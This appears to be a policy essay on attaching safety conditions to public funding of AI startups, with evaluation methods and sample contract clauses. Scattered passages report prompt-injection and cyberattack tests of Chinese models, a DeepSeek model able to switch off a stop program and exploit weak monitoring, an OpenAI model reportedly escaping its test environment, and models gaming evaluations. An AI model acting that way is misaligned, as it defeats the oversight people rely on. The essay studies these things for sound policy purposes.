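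Cautious officials might also choose companies that already look safe. The startups they fund would then have fewer accidents than others, even if the money hadn't changed any company's behaviour.

The subsidies for OpenClaw suggest that this fear varies in strength. Wuxi's draft included security requirements but Longgang's did not, although officials in both places faced the same national warnings.

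### Working on what the funder scores

Startups have good reason to concentrate on whatever earns them money. If a city pays a bonus for a filing, a startup may assign its safety engineers to content tests. Whether other safety work suffers depends on how easily the company can expand its team.

In Tsoy's extension to several kinds of safety, a firm chooses how much to invest in each kind separately, so a reward for content control leaves its spending on privacy unchanged. This assumes the firm can buy more of every kind at a steady price. A startup with two safety engineers can't, because if both spend a month preparing test questions for a filing, nobody checks whether the company's agent can read payroll files. The filing's security requirements might make up for some of this.

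Scoring the amount of safety work creates another problem, because safety and capability research can look alike. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell whether the computing is for safety or capability research. Even honest safety research can make a model more capable. For example, training an agent to follow instructions more reliably might both prevent accidents and help it complete longer tasks. A startup paid for each hour of safety computing could therefore report work it had already planned for its next product, and the government couldn't tell from the usage logs alone whether the subsidy had paid for anything new.

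## Measure whether funding has changed what startups do

Economic models can suggest how public money might change a startup's safety work, but an evaluator needs records of that work to find out whether it did. Most state-backed AI developers have weak safety records, but so do some developers without state money, and none of the scores below isolates the effect of funding.

### What to measure

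An evaluator can look for six kinds of evidence at companies that train their own models. At a startup that adapts someone else's model, the evaluator can mainly check whether the startup tests its own product before each release.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk evaluations published before release | The tests and their results for the model the company released | A company may test privately or publish only good results |
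| Outside testing | Who tested the model, when, and with what access | The developer may pay the testers or edit their findings |
| Risk policy | Which results would stop a release, and who decides | A company may ignore its policy or weaken it later |
| Safety staff | Full-time technical staff, by the type of harm they work on | A company may count people who mainly filter content |
| Resistance to misuse | How often models refuse harmful requests in identical tests | Results depend on how testers word the requests |
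| Incident reports | Incidents, near misses and what the company did about them | A company that looks harder for incidents will report more |

Published evaluations are the easiest to count, but the total depends on how you define a release. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes how the research firm SemiAnalysis studied 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Only 31 had a published safety result, and nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch.

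These percentages may make the developers look worse than they are. If a company publishes tests of one major model and then releases nine minor versions without any, its rate is 10%, even though the major model may pose most of the risk. The study also goes back to 2021, so it includes old models that were too weak to cause severe harm. An evaluator should count each developer's most capable models separately.

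Companies may also run tests that they don't publish. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had specially trained a model to test for deceptive or autonomous behaviour, but the institute's review of the published material on Z.ai's GLM-5 model found no such test. Counting only published tests would miss this work, but an evaluator who relied on the company's statement couldn't tell how thorough the test was.

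When companies do publish results, they choose which tests to include. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek reported, but with a model released eight months earlier on CAISI's tests, some of which were not public. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. These tests measured ability, but a developer could choose safety tests just as selectively.

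Outside testing helps with this problem if the testers are independent and start early enough. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished examining GPT-5.5 only after many of its staff had started using it. If the model had tried to sabotage the company's research, the tests might have come too late. Testers also need OpenAI's approval to publish anything about the period before release.

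A company can change its risk policy after receiving credit for it. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models become too dangerous. Recording only whether each company had a policy would miss these changes, so an evaluator should keep each version and compare the promises.

### What the latest AI Safety Index found

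The institute's July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven experts graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The highest possible score is 4.3.

The table leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, which are large technology companies or belong to them. Z.ai's investors include funds owned by Chinese cities such as Hangzhou and Zhuhai, and Mistral's include Bpifrance, France's public investment bank.

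| Company | Funding when the institute collected its evidence | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | State and private | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Mistral | State and private | 0.33 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No outside investors yet | 0.47 | F | F |
| Anthropic | Mainly private | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Mainly private | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| xAI | Mainly private | 0.65 | D- | D |

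The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and the national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek first appears in company records from July. DeepSeek's failing grade therefore describes the company before the state invested, so DeepSeek belongs with the companies that had no state money.

The two state-backed companies average 0.61 on safety and the four without state money average 1.52, but Anthropic and OpenAI account for the whole gap. Without them, the remaining two companies average 0.56, slightly less than the state-backed pair, so the comparison is very weak evidence about the effect of funding.

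Even the two groups are hard to define. Foreign sovereign wealth funds have invested in all three American companies, so an evaluator who counted any government's money as state funding would have only DeepSeek to compare them with.

The companies also face different laws. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. This may explain part of the American companies' lead in risk assessment, although xAI's grade suggests that the law doesn't ensure good work. The index gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to help them judge Chinese companies fairly, but still concluded that Z.ai's rating mostly reflected China's regulatory environment rather than the company's own leadership on safety.

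Z.ai may have scored higher than DeepSeek partly because it answered the institute's survey. It said it had practised its response to an AI emergency and could return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. It also has a written policy of telling regulators if a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk, while OpenAI reported having no such policy. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer, so any similar work they keep private could not raise their grades. Z.ai also admitted it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

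### What startups spend on safety

The index doesn't record safety budgets, but its survey included a question on how many technical staff work mainly on safety. Z.ai reported a safety centre with ten or more. If ten people each cost the company $150,000 a year (an invented figure), it would spend $1.5 million on them, or about 1.4% of its 2025 revenue. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that revenue at $105 million.

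This rough estimate provides little information about severe risks, because the team mainly works on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to get around the model's refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic named their safety teams but gave no staff numbers, so the survey can't show whether Z.ai spends an unusually small share of its income on safety.

An evaluator could measure the effect of a subsidy by surveying every applicant, including those the funder rejected. Applicants would report how much they spent on severe-risk evaluation, content control and security in the year before they applied and in each of the next two years. They should list public money separately from their own, so the evaluator can see whether the subsidy replaced money the companies would have spent anyway.

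Startups may exaggerate if they think their answers will affect their next grant. An independent researcher could collect the figures, promise not to show individual answers to the funder, and check some of the figures against invoices.

### Independent tests of Chinese models

Government testers have examined recent models from Z.ai and Moonshot. CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, found that the model's resistance to misuse depended heavily on the type of request. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

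GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. It did better on agent security. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to test whether the model would follow them, and no publicly known attack succeeded. An automated search for new attacks had more success, but it took longer to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other downloadable models tested.

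CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but it tested the American models through their developers' services, which add safeguards such as filters. Z.ai's own service might therefore refuse more requests than its model did in these tests. But anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals, so a skilled attacker could misuse it even if it had refused every harmful request.

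Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, also failed to refuse dangerous work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing bodies, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks. The testers gave it a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real attack would usually be harder.

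The joint assessment can't show whether Kimi K3 refuses less often than American models, because the testers turned off the American companies' additional safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. They also ran only a few tests. But they published the results on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. A funder with a suitable contract could have used the days in between to ask for stronger safeguards or a delay.

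Tests by foreign governments have another limitation. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Their report also recommends building an American alternative to Chinese models, so they have a political interest in the question. Researchers elsewhere can check some of the American tests because the models' weights and several of the tests are public.

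China has some testing capacity of its own. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing severe risks and an evaluation of those risks in Chinese and foreign models. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) calls this a significant step forward.

However, the laboratory also trains its own models, so it may be testing competitors. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to other companies' models before release. The paper also reports that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of following the rules. If so, state-backed startups may do little severe-risk testing until the rules or their funders require it.

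### Who signed safety commitments and who kept them

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. This is one of the easiest promises to check, because each company either has published one or hasn't.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Framework published by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Signed | No |
| Mistral | Signed | No |
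| DeepSeek | Not signed | No |
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes |
| xAI | Signed | Yes |

Neither of the state-backed companies in this table kept the promise, while all three mainly private companies published a framework. State funding may not explain the difference, because the three that published are American and may have had other reasons to do so, including the Californian law. Some of the frameworks are also weak. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI's framework doesn't specify who has the authority to act when a model reaches a risk threshold.

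DeepSeek did sign a set of Chinese commitments that are similar to the Seoul commitments. Elmgren and colleagues report that China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released the Chinese set in December 2024, signed by 17 companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. A slightly expanded version in July 2025 put more emphasis on preventing severe risks, but DeepSeek did not sign it.

A reader commenting on the article disputes what that absence means. The reader says that the second round was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first commitments. Those disclosures would be the companies' own accounts, so an evaluator should compare them with published tests and policies. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no published safety framework from DeepSeek.

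### Why a gap between companies is not an effect of funding

Suppose an evaluator records how many startups publish severe-risk evaluations before and after a subsidy begins. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded startups | 38% | 46% | +8 points |
| Comparable startups without funding | 25% | 31% | +6 points |
| Gap | 13 points | 15 points | +2 points |

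The final gap between funded and unfunded startups is 15 points, but it was already 13 points before anyone received money. Publication also rose by 6 points among the unfunded startups, perhaps because customers had started to ask for test results. Assuming it would have risen by the same amount among the funded startups without the subsidy, their rate would have reached 44%. It reached 46%, so the estimated effect of the subsidy is 2 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

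The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the subsidy, both groups' rates would have risen by the same number of points, but they might instead have risen by the same proportion. The unfunded group's rate rose by 24%, from 25% to 31%. If the funded group's rate had also risen by 24%, it would have reached about 47%, which would mean the subsidy lowered publication by about one point. An evaluator can use data from several earlier years to see which assumption fits better.

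With 100 startups in each group, and assuming none stopped publishing once it had started, the 95% confidence interval for the subsidy's effect would run from about −5 to +9 points, so the subsidy could have done some harm, nothing or a fair amount of good. Distinguishing an effect of 2 points from zero would take about 1,250 startups in each group. China's national list had only 1,245 filed AI services in October 2026, so a study of model developers could probably detect only much larger effects.

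The funded startups in the example may have started 13 points ahead because officials preferred larger or more careful companies. Selection could also make funded startups look less careful. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese startups planning to expand abroad often resist state shareholders, because state ownership can cause trouble in foreign markets. If foreign customers also ask for safety tests, companies that avoid state money would publish more of them than funded ones, even if the money had no effect.

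Companies that close can distort the comparison too. Suppose careless startups are more likely to fail, but a subsidy keeps some of them in business. The funded group would then look less safe than the unfunded one, because more of the careless unfunded startups would have closed and dropped out of the data. An evaluator should follow every startup from the beginning and record when and why any that close do so.

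### Compare startups just above and below a cutoff

The most convincing design here compares applicants that barely won funding with those that barely lost. Howell used it to study American energy grants, and it would work for safety practices if a funder scored its applicants and kept the scores.

Suppose a city scores applicants out of 100 and funds those with 70 or more. A year later, an evaluator would compare how many startups just above and just below 70 had run a severe-risk evaluation, paid for outside tests or written a risk policy. If the funded startups had done more of these things, the subsidy would be the most likely reason.

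The design fails if officials can raise a favourite's score from 69 to 70, because the winners would then differ from the losers in their political connections. An unusual cluster of scores just above the cutoff would be a warning sign. The evaluator should also check that the two groups had similar safety records before they applied.

Many Chinese voucher programmes have no such cutoff, because the city pays every eligible company that applies before the money runs out. European programmes may be more suitable. The earlier EuroHPC call for AI projects required at least ten points out of 15, so researchers could compare applicants who scored just above and just below ten. They would need to pool many rounds, since a single round might have only a few applicants near the cutoff.

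The result would apply only to startups near the cutoff. A small company that barely qualifies for computing time may respond very differently from DeepSeek, which can choose its investors. The funder would also have to persuade unsuccessful applicants to share their safety records, perhaps by paying them a small fee to complete the survey.

### Compare cities that introduced vouchers at different times

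Chinese cities have introduced compute vouchers in different years, so researchers can compare startups in a city that has just introduced them with startups in cities that haven't yet. National changes, such as the filing standard that took effect in November 2025, should affect both groups and mostly cancel out in the comparison.

Researchers should compare cities that introduce vouchers only with cities that have not yet introduced them. Suppose vouchers raise the share of startups that run safety tests by 2 points in their first year and another 4 in their second. City A introduces vouchers in 2025 and City B in 2026. During 2026, B's share rises by 2 points and A's by 4. A researcher who used A as the comparison for B would estimate an effect of −2 points, even though vouchers raised the share in both cities.

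Cities also choose when to introduce vouchers. If those with fast-growing AI companies do so first, their startups might have hired more safety staff even without them. Researchers can check whether startups in different cities were following similar trends before the vouchers began. They should also assign each startup to the city where it was based before the policy, because some companies move to collect subsidies.

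Comparing all eligible startups in each city is safer than comparing only those that claimed the voucher, since the ones that apply may be better organised. Suppose a fifth of eligible startups use the voucher, and the citywide share that runs safety tests rises by 1 percentage point more than in the comparison cities. If the voucher affected only its users, it raised the share among them by about 5 points. But it might also affect other startups, for example if subsidised companies hire engineers away from them.

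Researchers would probably have to collect the safety data themselves. According to Graylin and colleagues, China's regional leaders are assessed on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. Cities therefore have more reason to record how many people a subsidised startup employs than whether it tested its model for severe risks.

### Compare DeepSeek before and after June 2026

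DeepSeek took its first outside funding in June 2026, but comparing its records from before and after could mislead because its overall grade was already falling by then. It dropped from a D in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to an F in the summer edition. In October 2026, a Chinese AI-safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in its earlier ones, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). But the model could still switch off a program designed to stop it and exploit weak monitoring. It could also follow deceptive instructions in long tasks.

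This improvement is weak evidence that investors changed DeepSeek's behaviour. The company may have planned the new controls before June, since a model takes months to develop. Other developers were also under growing pressure to take severe risks seriously. Graylin and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Xi Jinping discussed AI safety at a major conference in Shanghai. A fair comparison would use a model that DeepSeek began developing after the funding round and check whether other developers improved as much.

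CAISI found security shortcomings in DeepSeek's earlier models in 2025, but testing methods have changed since then, so anyone comparing those results with newer ones could mistake an easier test for a safer model. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, researchers can avoid this by downloading its old and new models and giving them all the same tests today. Those tests wouldn't cover any filters in DeepSeek's own app.

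The researcher would then need a comparison for DeepSeek, such as a weighted average of other Chinese developers whose results followed a similar path before June 2026. Moonshot would be a poor choice because it also took new state money in the first half of the year. Alibaba might be better, but it is a much larger company with its own cloud business.

Even a large difference might be due to chance. If a researcher compared nine developers and funding had no effect, DeepSeek would still have about a one-in-nine chance of showing the biggest improvement. Evidence from DeepSeek's contracts or staff about why it changed its tests would therefore be more useful than measuring its safety score more precisely.

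## Write and enforce terms that pay for safety work

The main test of a safety condition is additionality, meaning whether it leads startups to do safety work they would not otherwise have done. *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) applies the same test to public support for industry in general. It compares ten programmes, including German building loans and American chip subsidies, by the behaviour each government wanted to change, how far firms could negotiate the terms, who took the risks and profits, and how officials checked compliance. None of the programmes concerned AI safety, and the paper describes their terms more thoroughly than their effects, but a funder can learn from them which terms governments have managed to enforce.

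The funder has to decide which harm to target, which firms to cover, what evidence to require, who will check it, when to pay and what to do after a breach. It should decide in that order because, for instance, it can't choose a tester before it knows what the test is for.

### Choose the harm before the firms

Public money probably adds most to safety where a failure would harm people other than the startup's customers, as in a cyberattack, and least where customers already punish failures. A funder that wants startups to test for harm to outsiders has to name that harm in the contract. If the contract only mentions "safety", a startup could submit test results for its word filter instead.

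Safety terms need to cover only one or two harms. Mazzucato and Rodrik warn that a "shopping list" of conditions can stifle innovation, and NEIS Center's *Industrial Policy Conditionality* adds that badly designed social conditions can make a programme too burdensome to join. The US CHIPS Act came with terms on childcare, share buybacks, training and investment in China. After the change of government in 2025, officials reviewed the conditions that did not fit the new president's policies, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint (2025). GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that by April 2026 officials had renegotiated agreements with 14 companies. Nine got new workforce terms, and the changes included dropping childcare requirements. Officials could drop a safety term just as easily if they saw it as a side issue.

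The funder should then apply the terms to the firms that could cause the harm, whatever their size. A team of three that retrains a powerful downloadable model to find software flaws may be more dangerous than a company of 300 that sells a scheduling tool.

Company size matters more when choosing between a bonus and a strict requirement. Mazzucato and Rodrik cite a study of British regional grants by Criscuolo and three co-authors, in which raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10%. Small companies accounted for most of the effect, while larger ones accepted the subsidy but changed little. If safety work responds in the same way, a large developer would probably collect a bonus for work it already does, so a strict requirement would be more effective. But the study measured jobs, so this is only a rough guide.

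### Pay for an honest test, not a good score

KfW, a German state bank, offered low-interest loans for energy-efficient buildings and cancelled part of the debt only after an expert had certified the finished work. In 2020, it cancelled 40% of the loan for the most efficient renovations. This worked because an expert can measure how much energy a building needs.

AI safety is much harder to measure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A startup paid for passing would also have a reason to choose an easy test. The funder should therefore pay for a thorough test whatever the result, and use separate terms to decide whether a startup may release a model that does badly.

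The evidence should be a report on the exact version of the model the startup plans to release. It should give the results for each harm, describe how hard the testers tried to get around the model's refusals, and list what the startup changed afterwards. Mazzucato and Rodrik recommend setting a clear goal and letting firms decide how to reach it. Here the goal might be to find out whether the model can break into a company network without expert help. The testers could then choose their own methods, and the requirement would go out of date more slowly than a fixed list of questions.

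Neither the startup nor an incubator that owns shares in it should choose who checks the report. The funder can hire the tester itself. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, requires recipients of its alignment research grants to have an independent auditor confirm that the money went on the agreed work. DSIT can also inspect their records for seven years after the grant ends. An accountant can confirm that a startup paid for a red-team test but can't judge whether the test was any good, so an AI funder also needs a technical tester.

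Insurers might also do some of the checking, since they lose money when a client causes harm. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, notes that insurers can monitor their clients and refuse cover to careless ones. But critics have documented insurers that encouraged box-ticking or helped clients hide information.

Local politicians should have little say in whether a report is good enough. They influenced which projects won funding from Italy's Law 488 programme, which gave about €26 billion to investment projects between 1996 and 2007. A study that Mazzucato and Rodrik cite concluded that relying more on objective measures would have cut the programme's costs substantially.

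### Hold back enough money to matter

Under the CHIPS programme, a company estimates when it will finish each milestone and loses the payment if it misses a later due date. Officials pay only after they have seen proof. If the company misses the final date for the whole project, the government may demand earlier payments back. GAO found that by April 2026, 11 companies had received payments for 24 milestones. They had met every due date and had finished about half of the milestones by their own earlier estimates.

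This is encouraging, but the companies also wanted their factories finished. A startup may gain nothing from a severe-risk evaluation, so the payment has to provide more of the incentive. Suppose a test costs 300,000 yuan and delays a release by a month, which costs the startup another 500,000 yuan in profit. If the city holds back only 600,000 yuan of the grant until it sees the report, the startup still saves 200,000 yuan by skipping the test.

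If the city pays the tester directly, the startup saves only the 500,000 yuan cost of the delay by skipping the test, so holding back 600,000 yuan is enough. Direct payment also helps startups with little cash. DSIT pays grant recipients only after they have done the work and paid for it themselves, which many young firms couldn't afford. Another solution is to pay in stages, as officials did with the British regional grants. They made a small first payment to start a project, then paid the rest as the company met targets such as creating jobs.

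### Penalties that officials can use

The harshest CHIPS Act penalty protects national security. Recipients may not expand most chip manufacturing in "countries of concern", including China, for ten years, and the final rule (Federal Register, 2023) lets the US Department of Commerce take back the whole award if they do. Mazzucato and Rodrik found the Act much less clear about what happens if an audit uncovers other problems.

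A large chipmaker could repay its award, but a startup that has spent its grant on computing probably couldn't. With startups, the funder should rely mainly on withholding money it has not yet paid. ARPA-E, an American agency that funds risky energy research, pays in phases and can withdraw funding from projects that miss their targets.

Penalties should also grow with the size of the breach. In ScotWind, Scotland's programme for leasing the seabed to wind farms, developers state how much they will spend with suppliers. They lose the final lease if they spend less than 25% of that commitment. A developer that promised £100 million could spend £26 million and keep its lease. An AI funder could instead divide the held-back money among the agreed tests, so a startup that ran three of four would lose a quarter of it.

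DSIT's contract has a good procedure for breaches. Officials tell the recipient what went wrong and how to fix it, and give it a reasonable time to do so if they think the breach can be fixed. They can then suspend or reduce the grant, demand repayment or end the agreement. A startup with a late report might only need a new deadline, while one that concealed a serious incident should have to repay money. The funder should never cut a grant because a startup reported an incident honestly, or startups will report fewer incidents.

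### How each type of condition can fail

| Type of condition | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | Officials can check it cheaply, before they pay anything | Firms that already qualify change nothing |
| Bonus | Firms that can't comply yet still get basic support | The funder pays careful firms for work they had already planned |
| Technical requirement | It applies to the system that public money helped to build | It goes out of date, or firms meet the wording and miss the purpose |
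| Money reserved for safety | Firms can afford work they would otherwise skip | Firms cancel their own spending or relabel product work as safety |
| Repayment after a breach | It costs the funder little unless a firm breaks the terms | The firm has no money left, or officials don't want to demand it |
| Free shared testing | Small firms can test at no cost, and the funder can compare results | Firms ignore the service, learn its questions or cut their own tests |

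Combining conditions can remove some of these weaknesses. For example, free testing works better if recipients have to use it, and that requirement is easier to justify because they don't have to pay for the test.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund evaluations of advanced AI as a public good, as they do measurement standards, and protect the evaluators from the companies they test. It also suggests that the market may pay expert evaluators less than their work is worth to society. Few cities could afford to hire these experts and keep writing new test questions. A national testing body could serve every incubator in the country and keep its best questions secret.

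### Reserve money without paying for the same work twice

A city gives a startup 10 million yuan and requires it to spend 1 million of that on evaluation. The startup had already planned to spend 800,000 yuan of its own money on evaluation. It can now spend the reserved million as agreed and move its own 800,000 to marketing. Its accounts will show 1 million yuan of evaluation, but only 200,000 is new, so the city has paid 5 yuan for each extra yuan of evaluation. If the startup had planned to spend 1 million or more, the requirement might add nothing.

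The city could also require the startup to keep up its own spending, measured against a baseline budget. The table assumes that the startup spends as little as the terms allow.

| Terms of the grant | Total evaluation (yuan) | New evaluation (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million reserved, with no baseline | 1 million | 200,000 |
| Baseline at the 800,000 the startup really planned | 1.8 million | 1 million |
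| Baseline at 300,000, because the startup understated its plan | 1.3 million | 500,000 |
| Baseline at last year's audited spending of 600,000 | 1.6 million | 800,000 |

Audited spending is harder to falsify than a plan, but a new company may not have any. A baseline also requires more from careful startups. One that spent nothing last year would only have to spend the reserved million, while one that spent 600,000 would also have to find another 600,000. The city could avoid this by setting the same minimum for all firms that build similar systems.

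The baseline should cover several years, because a startup might just do next year's tests early. An early study of Italy's Law 488 found that subsidised firms invested more at first but that the gain later faded, perhaps because they had made planned investments sooner. Later studies, however, found lasting increases.

A named deliverable gives the city more control over what it buys. If the startup had planned only privacy tests, the city could spend the reserved million on a report about cyberattacks. The whole report would be new work. The startup might still cancel its privacy tests, so the city would also need the baseline to protect them.

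Outside testing makes it harder for a startup to relabel product work as safety work. The city could keep the million and hire a tester, who would have no reason to count an engineer's work on a new feature as evaluation. The city would also see the results directly. But the startup could still cancel a similar test it had planned.

To prevent double payment, DSIT's contract also bars recipients from claiming for work that another source already funds in full or that the law requires them to do. The ban on paying for legal duties would rule out many of the Chinese bonuses for filings.

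### Two sample clauses

A firm that builds a booking assistant on someone else's model needs a short clause that requires little work. The terms and numbers in both clauses below are suggestions.

> Before each major release, the Company will run the Funder's free tests for data leaks and unauthorised actions. It will send the Funder a record, no longer than two pages, of the results and the faults it fixed. It will report any serious incident within three working days. The Funder will pay the last 10% of the grant when it receives the first complete record. Poor results and reported incidents will not reduce this payment. If the Company hides an incident, the Funder may reclaim the payment.

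With a grant of 200,000 yuan, the last payment would be 20,000 yuan. If the tests took one engineer three days at 2,000 yuan a day, they would cost 6,000 yuan, so the firm would still have a good reason to run them.

A developer of large models needs a stricter clause, because its mistakes could be much more serious.

> At least 30 days before the Developer releases a Covered Model, publishes its weights or gives most of its staff access, it will give the final version to a tester whom the Funder chooses and pays. The tester will check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or evade human control. The Developer will not proceed until it has answered each serious finding in writing and the tester has confirmed that the model is within the limits in Annex A. The Developer will spend at least the amount in Annex B on safety each year from its own funds. The Funder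 will hold back 20% of the grant until the Developer has met these terms. The tester may publish a summary that leaves out details useful to attackers.

The contract should define a "Covered Model" by its abilities as well as its training compute, so that the clause also covers efficient models that need less compute. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the limits in Annex A should apply to the model without its safeguards. The 30-day deadline also applies to staff access, to avoid late testing like that of GPT-5.5.

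The small firm's clause can be the same for everyone, which saves time. The developer's annexes will need negotiation because its models and risks are unusual. Funders could also let firms choose how to comply, such as by using the free tests or submitting an equivalent test of their own. Reid describes this approach in other industries as promising but notes that there is little evidence yet on how well it works.

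### Buy safety research directly

Governments can also pay researchers for safety work without involving a startup. The largest recent example in Britain is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute launched with other funders in July 2025. It funds research on making AI systems act as people intend and stay under human control.

The project attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60, fewer than 8% of the applications. The chosen projects receive £27 million in total, an average of about £450,000 each. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another supports economists who study how rules and incentives could help control AI.

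The institute announced these grants in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the research. It said applications for another round would open in the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who planned to apply again may have to look elsewhere, so a funder that wants steady progress should commit money for several years.

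Buying research has a clear advantage over reserved money because any startup can use a method once the researchers publish it, but no startup has to use it. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the funding, about a fifth, and large developers like OpenAI have the staff to adopt new methods quickly. A small firm would probably need a ready-made tool, so public funders could pay an incubator to turn the best methods into tests that its startups can run.

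A city would need to change DSIT's contract before using it for startups. The contract covers only non-commercial research, so a company couldn't use the grant to test a product it plans to sell.

### If startups move somewhere with fewer conditions

Chinese districts compete for startups, which can compare the subsidies on offer. A startup will usually accept a condition if meeting it costs less than the extra money the subsidy provides. An offer of 3 million yuan with a required test that costs the startup 200,000 is still better than a rival district's 2.7 million with no test. If the rival also offers 3 million, the test puts the first district at a disadvantage, which it could reduce by paying for the test.

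A national minimum would work better. Ministries could require the same test in every local voucher programme, and EuroHPC could require it at all its AI Factories. The CHIPS terms were national, so a chipmaker couldn't avoid them by building in a different state. By July 2026, 24 companies had accepted awards, though this doesn't show how many others stayed away because of the terms.

Moving abroad is harder to prevent. A company that leaves to avoid a severe-risk evaluation gives up the subsidy but can still release its model worldwide. To make leaving less attractive, funders in different countries could agree on similar tests, which would also save startups from repeating them.

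### If checks overwhelm the smallest firms

This objection holds for outside tests, which can use up much of a small grant. The small firm's clause avoids this problem by using free tests and a two-page record. Officials should also accept a report the firm has already written for a customer or regulator if it covers the same harm.

Some small firms would still need the stricter clause because their systems are dangerous. For these firms, the funder should pay for the outside test in addition to the grant. If it can't afford to, it should fund fewer such projects.

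### If officials won't punish a national champion

The CHIPS programme gives good reason to worry about this. In August 2025, the government took a 9.9% stake in Intel. In exchange, it removed the milestones Intel had not yet met and agreed to treat the company's projects as complete once Intel had spent the amount of its awards on eligible costs, which GAO reports it had already done. By April 2026, Intel had received $7.865 billion, about 60% of what the programme had paid out, and no longer had to report progress on the old milestones.

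Intel also announced that the government had given up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant and to share in the profits. The government received no board seat or special access to information with its shares, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It therefore gave up much of its influence over how Intel uses the money. South Korea had a similar problem from the 1970s, when it offered rescue packages to struggling conglomerates that had become too important to fail.

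Holding money back makes a penalty easier to apply, because officials only have to wait for the report before paying. A separate testing body could decide whether the company has met the terms, and the contract could require officials to publish any changes to them. A determined government could still rewrite the agreement, but the public would learn about it, as Americans did in Intel's case, partly because Congress had ordered regular audits. Funding terms will still have little influence on a company like DeepSeek, which can replace the state's money with other funding.

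### If a general law would do better

For severe risks, a good law would work better than funding terms, because it also covers companies that take no public money. Tsoy finds that audits and fines increase safety work without using public funds, although they reduce companies' profits and might slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies increase both safety work and profits, but taxpayers pay for them.

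Funding terms are most useful where the law doesn't yet require a test or where small firms can't afford one. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that regulation and public investment complement each other, since rules can prevent harm but do little to give people access to AI. Funders can also try a test on a few dozen recipients to find out what it costs and how often it gives false alarms before legislators require it of everyone.

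The funder should stop paying for a test once the law requires it. KfW, for example, stopped funding an efficiency standard that became the legal minimum for new buildings in Germany in 2023.
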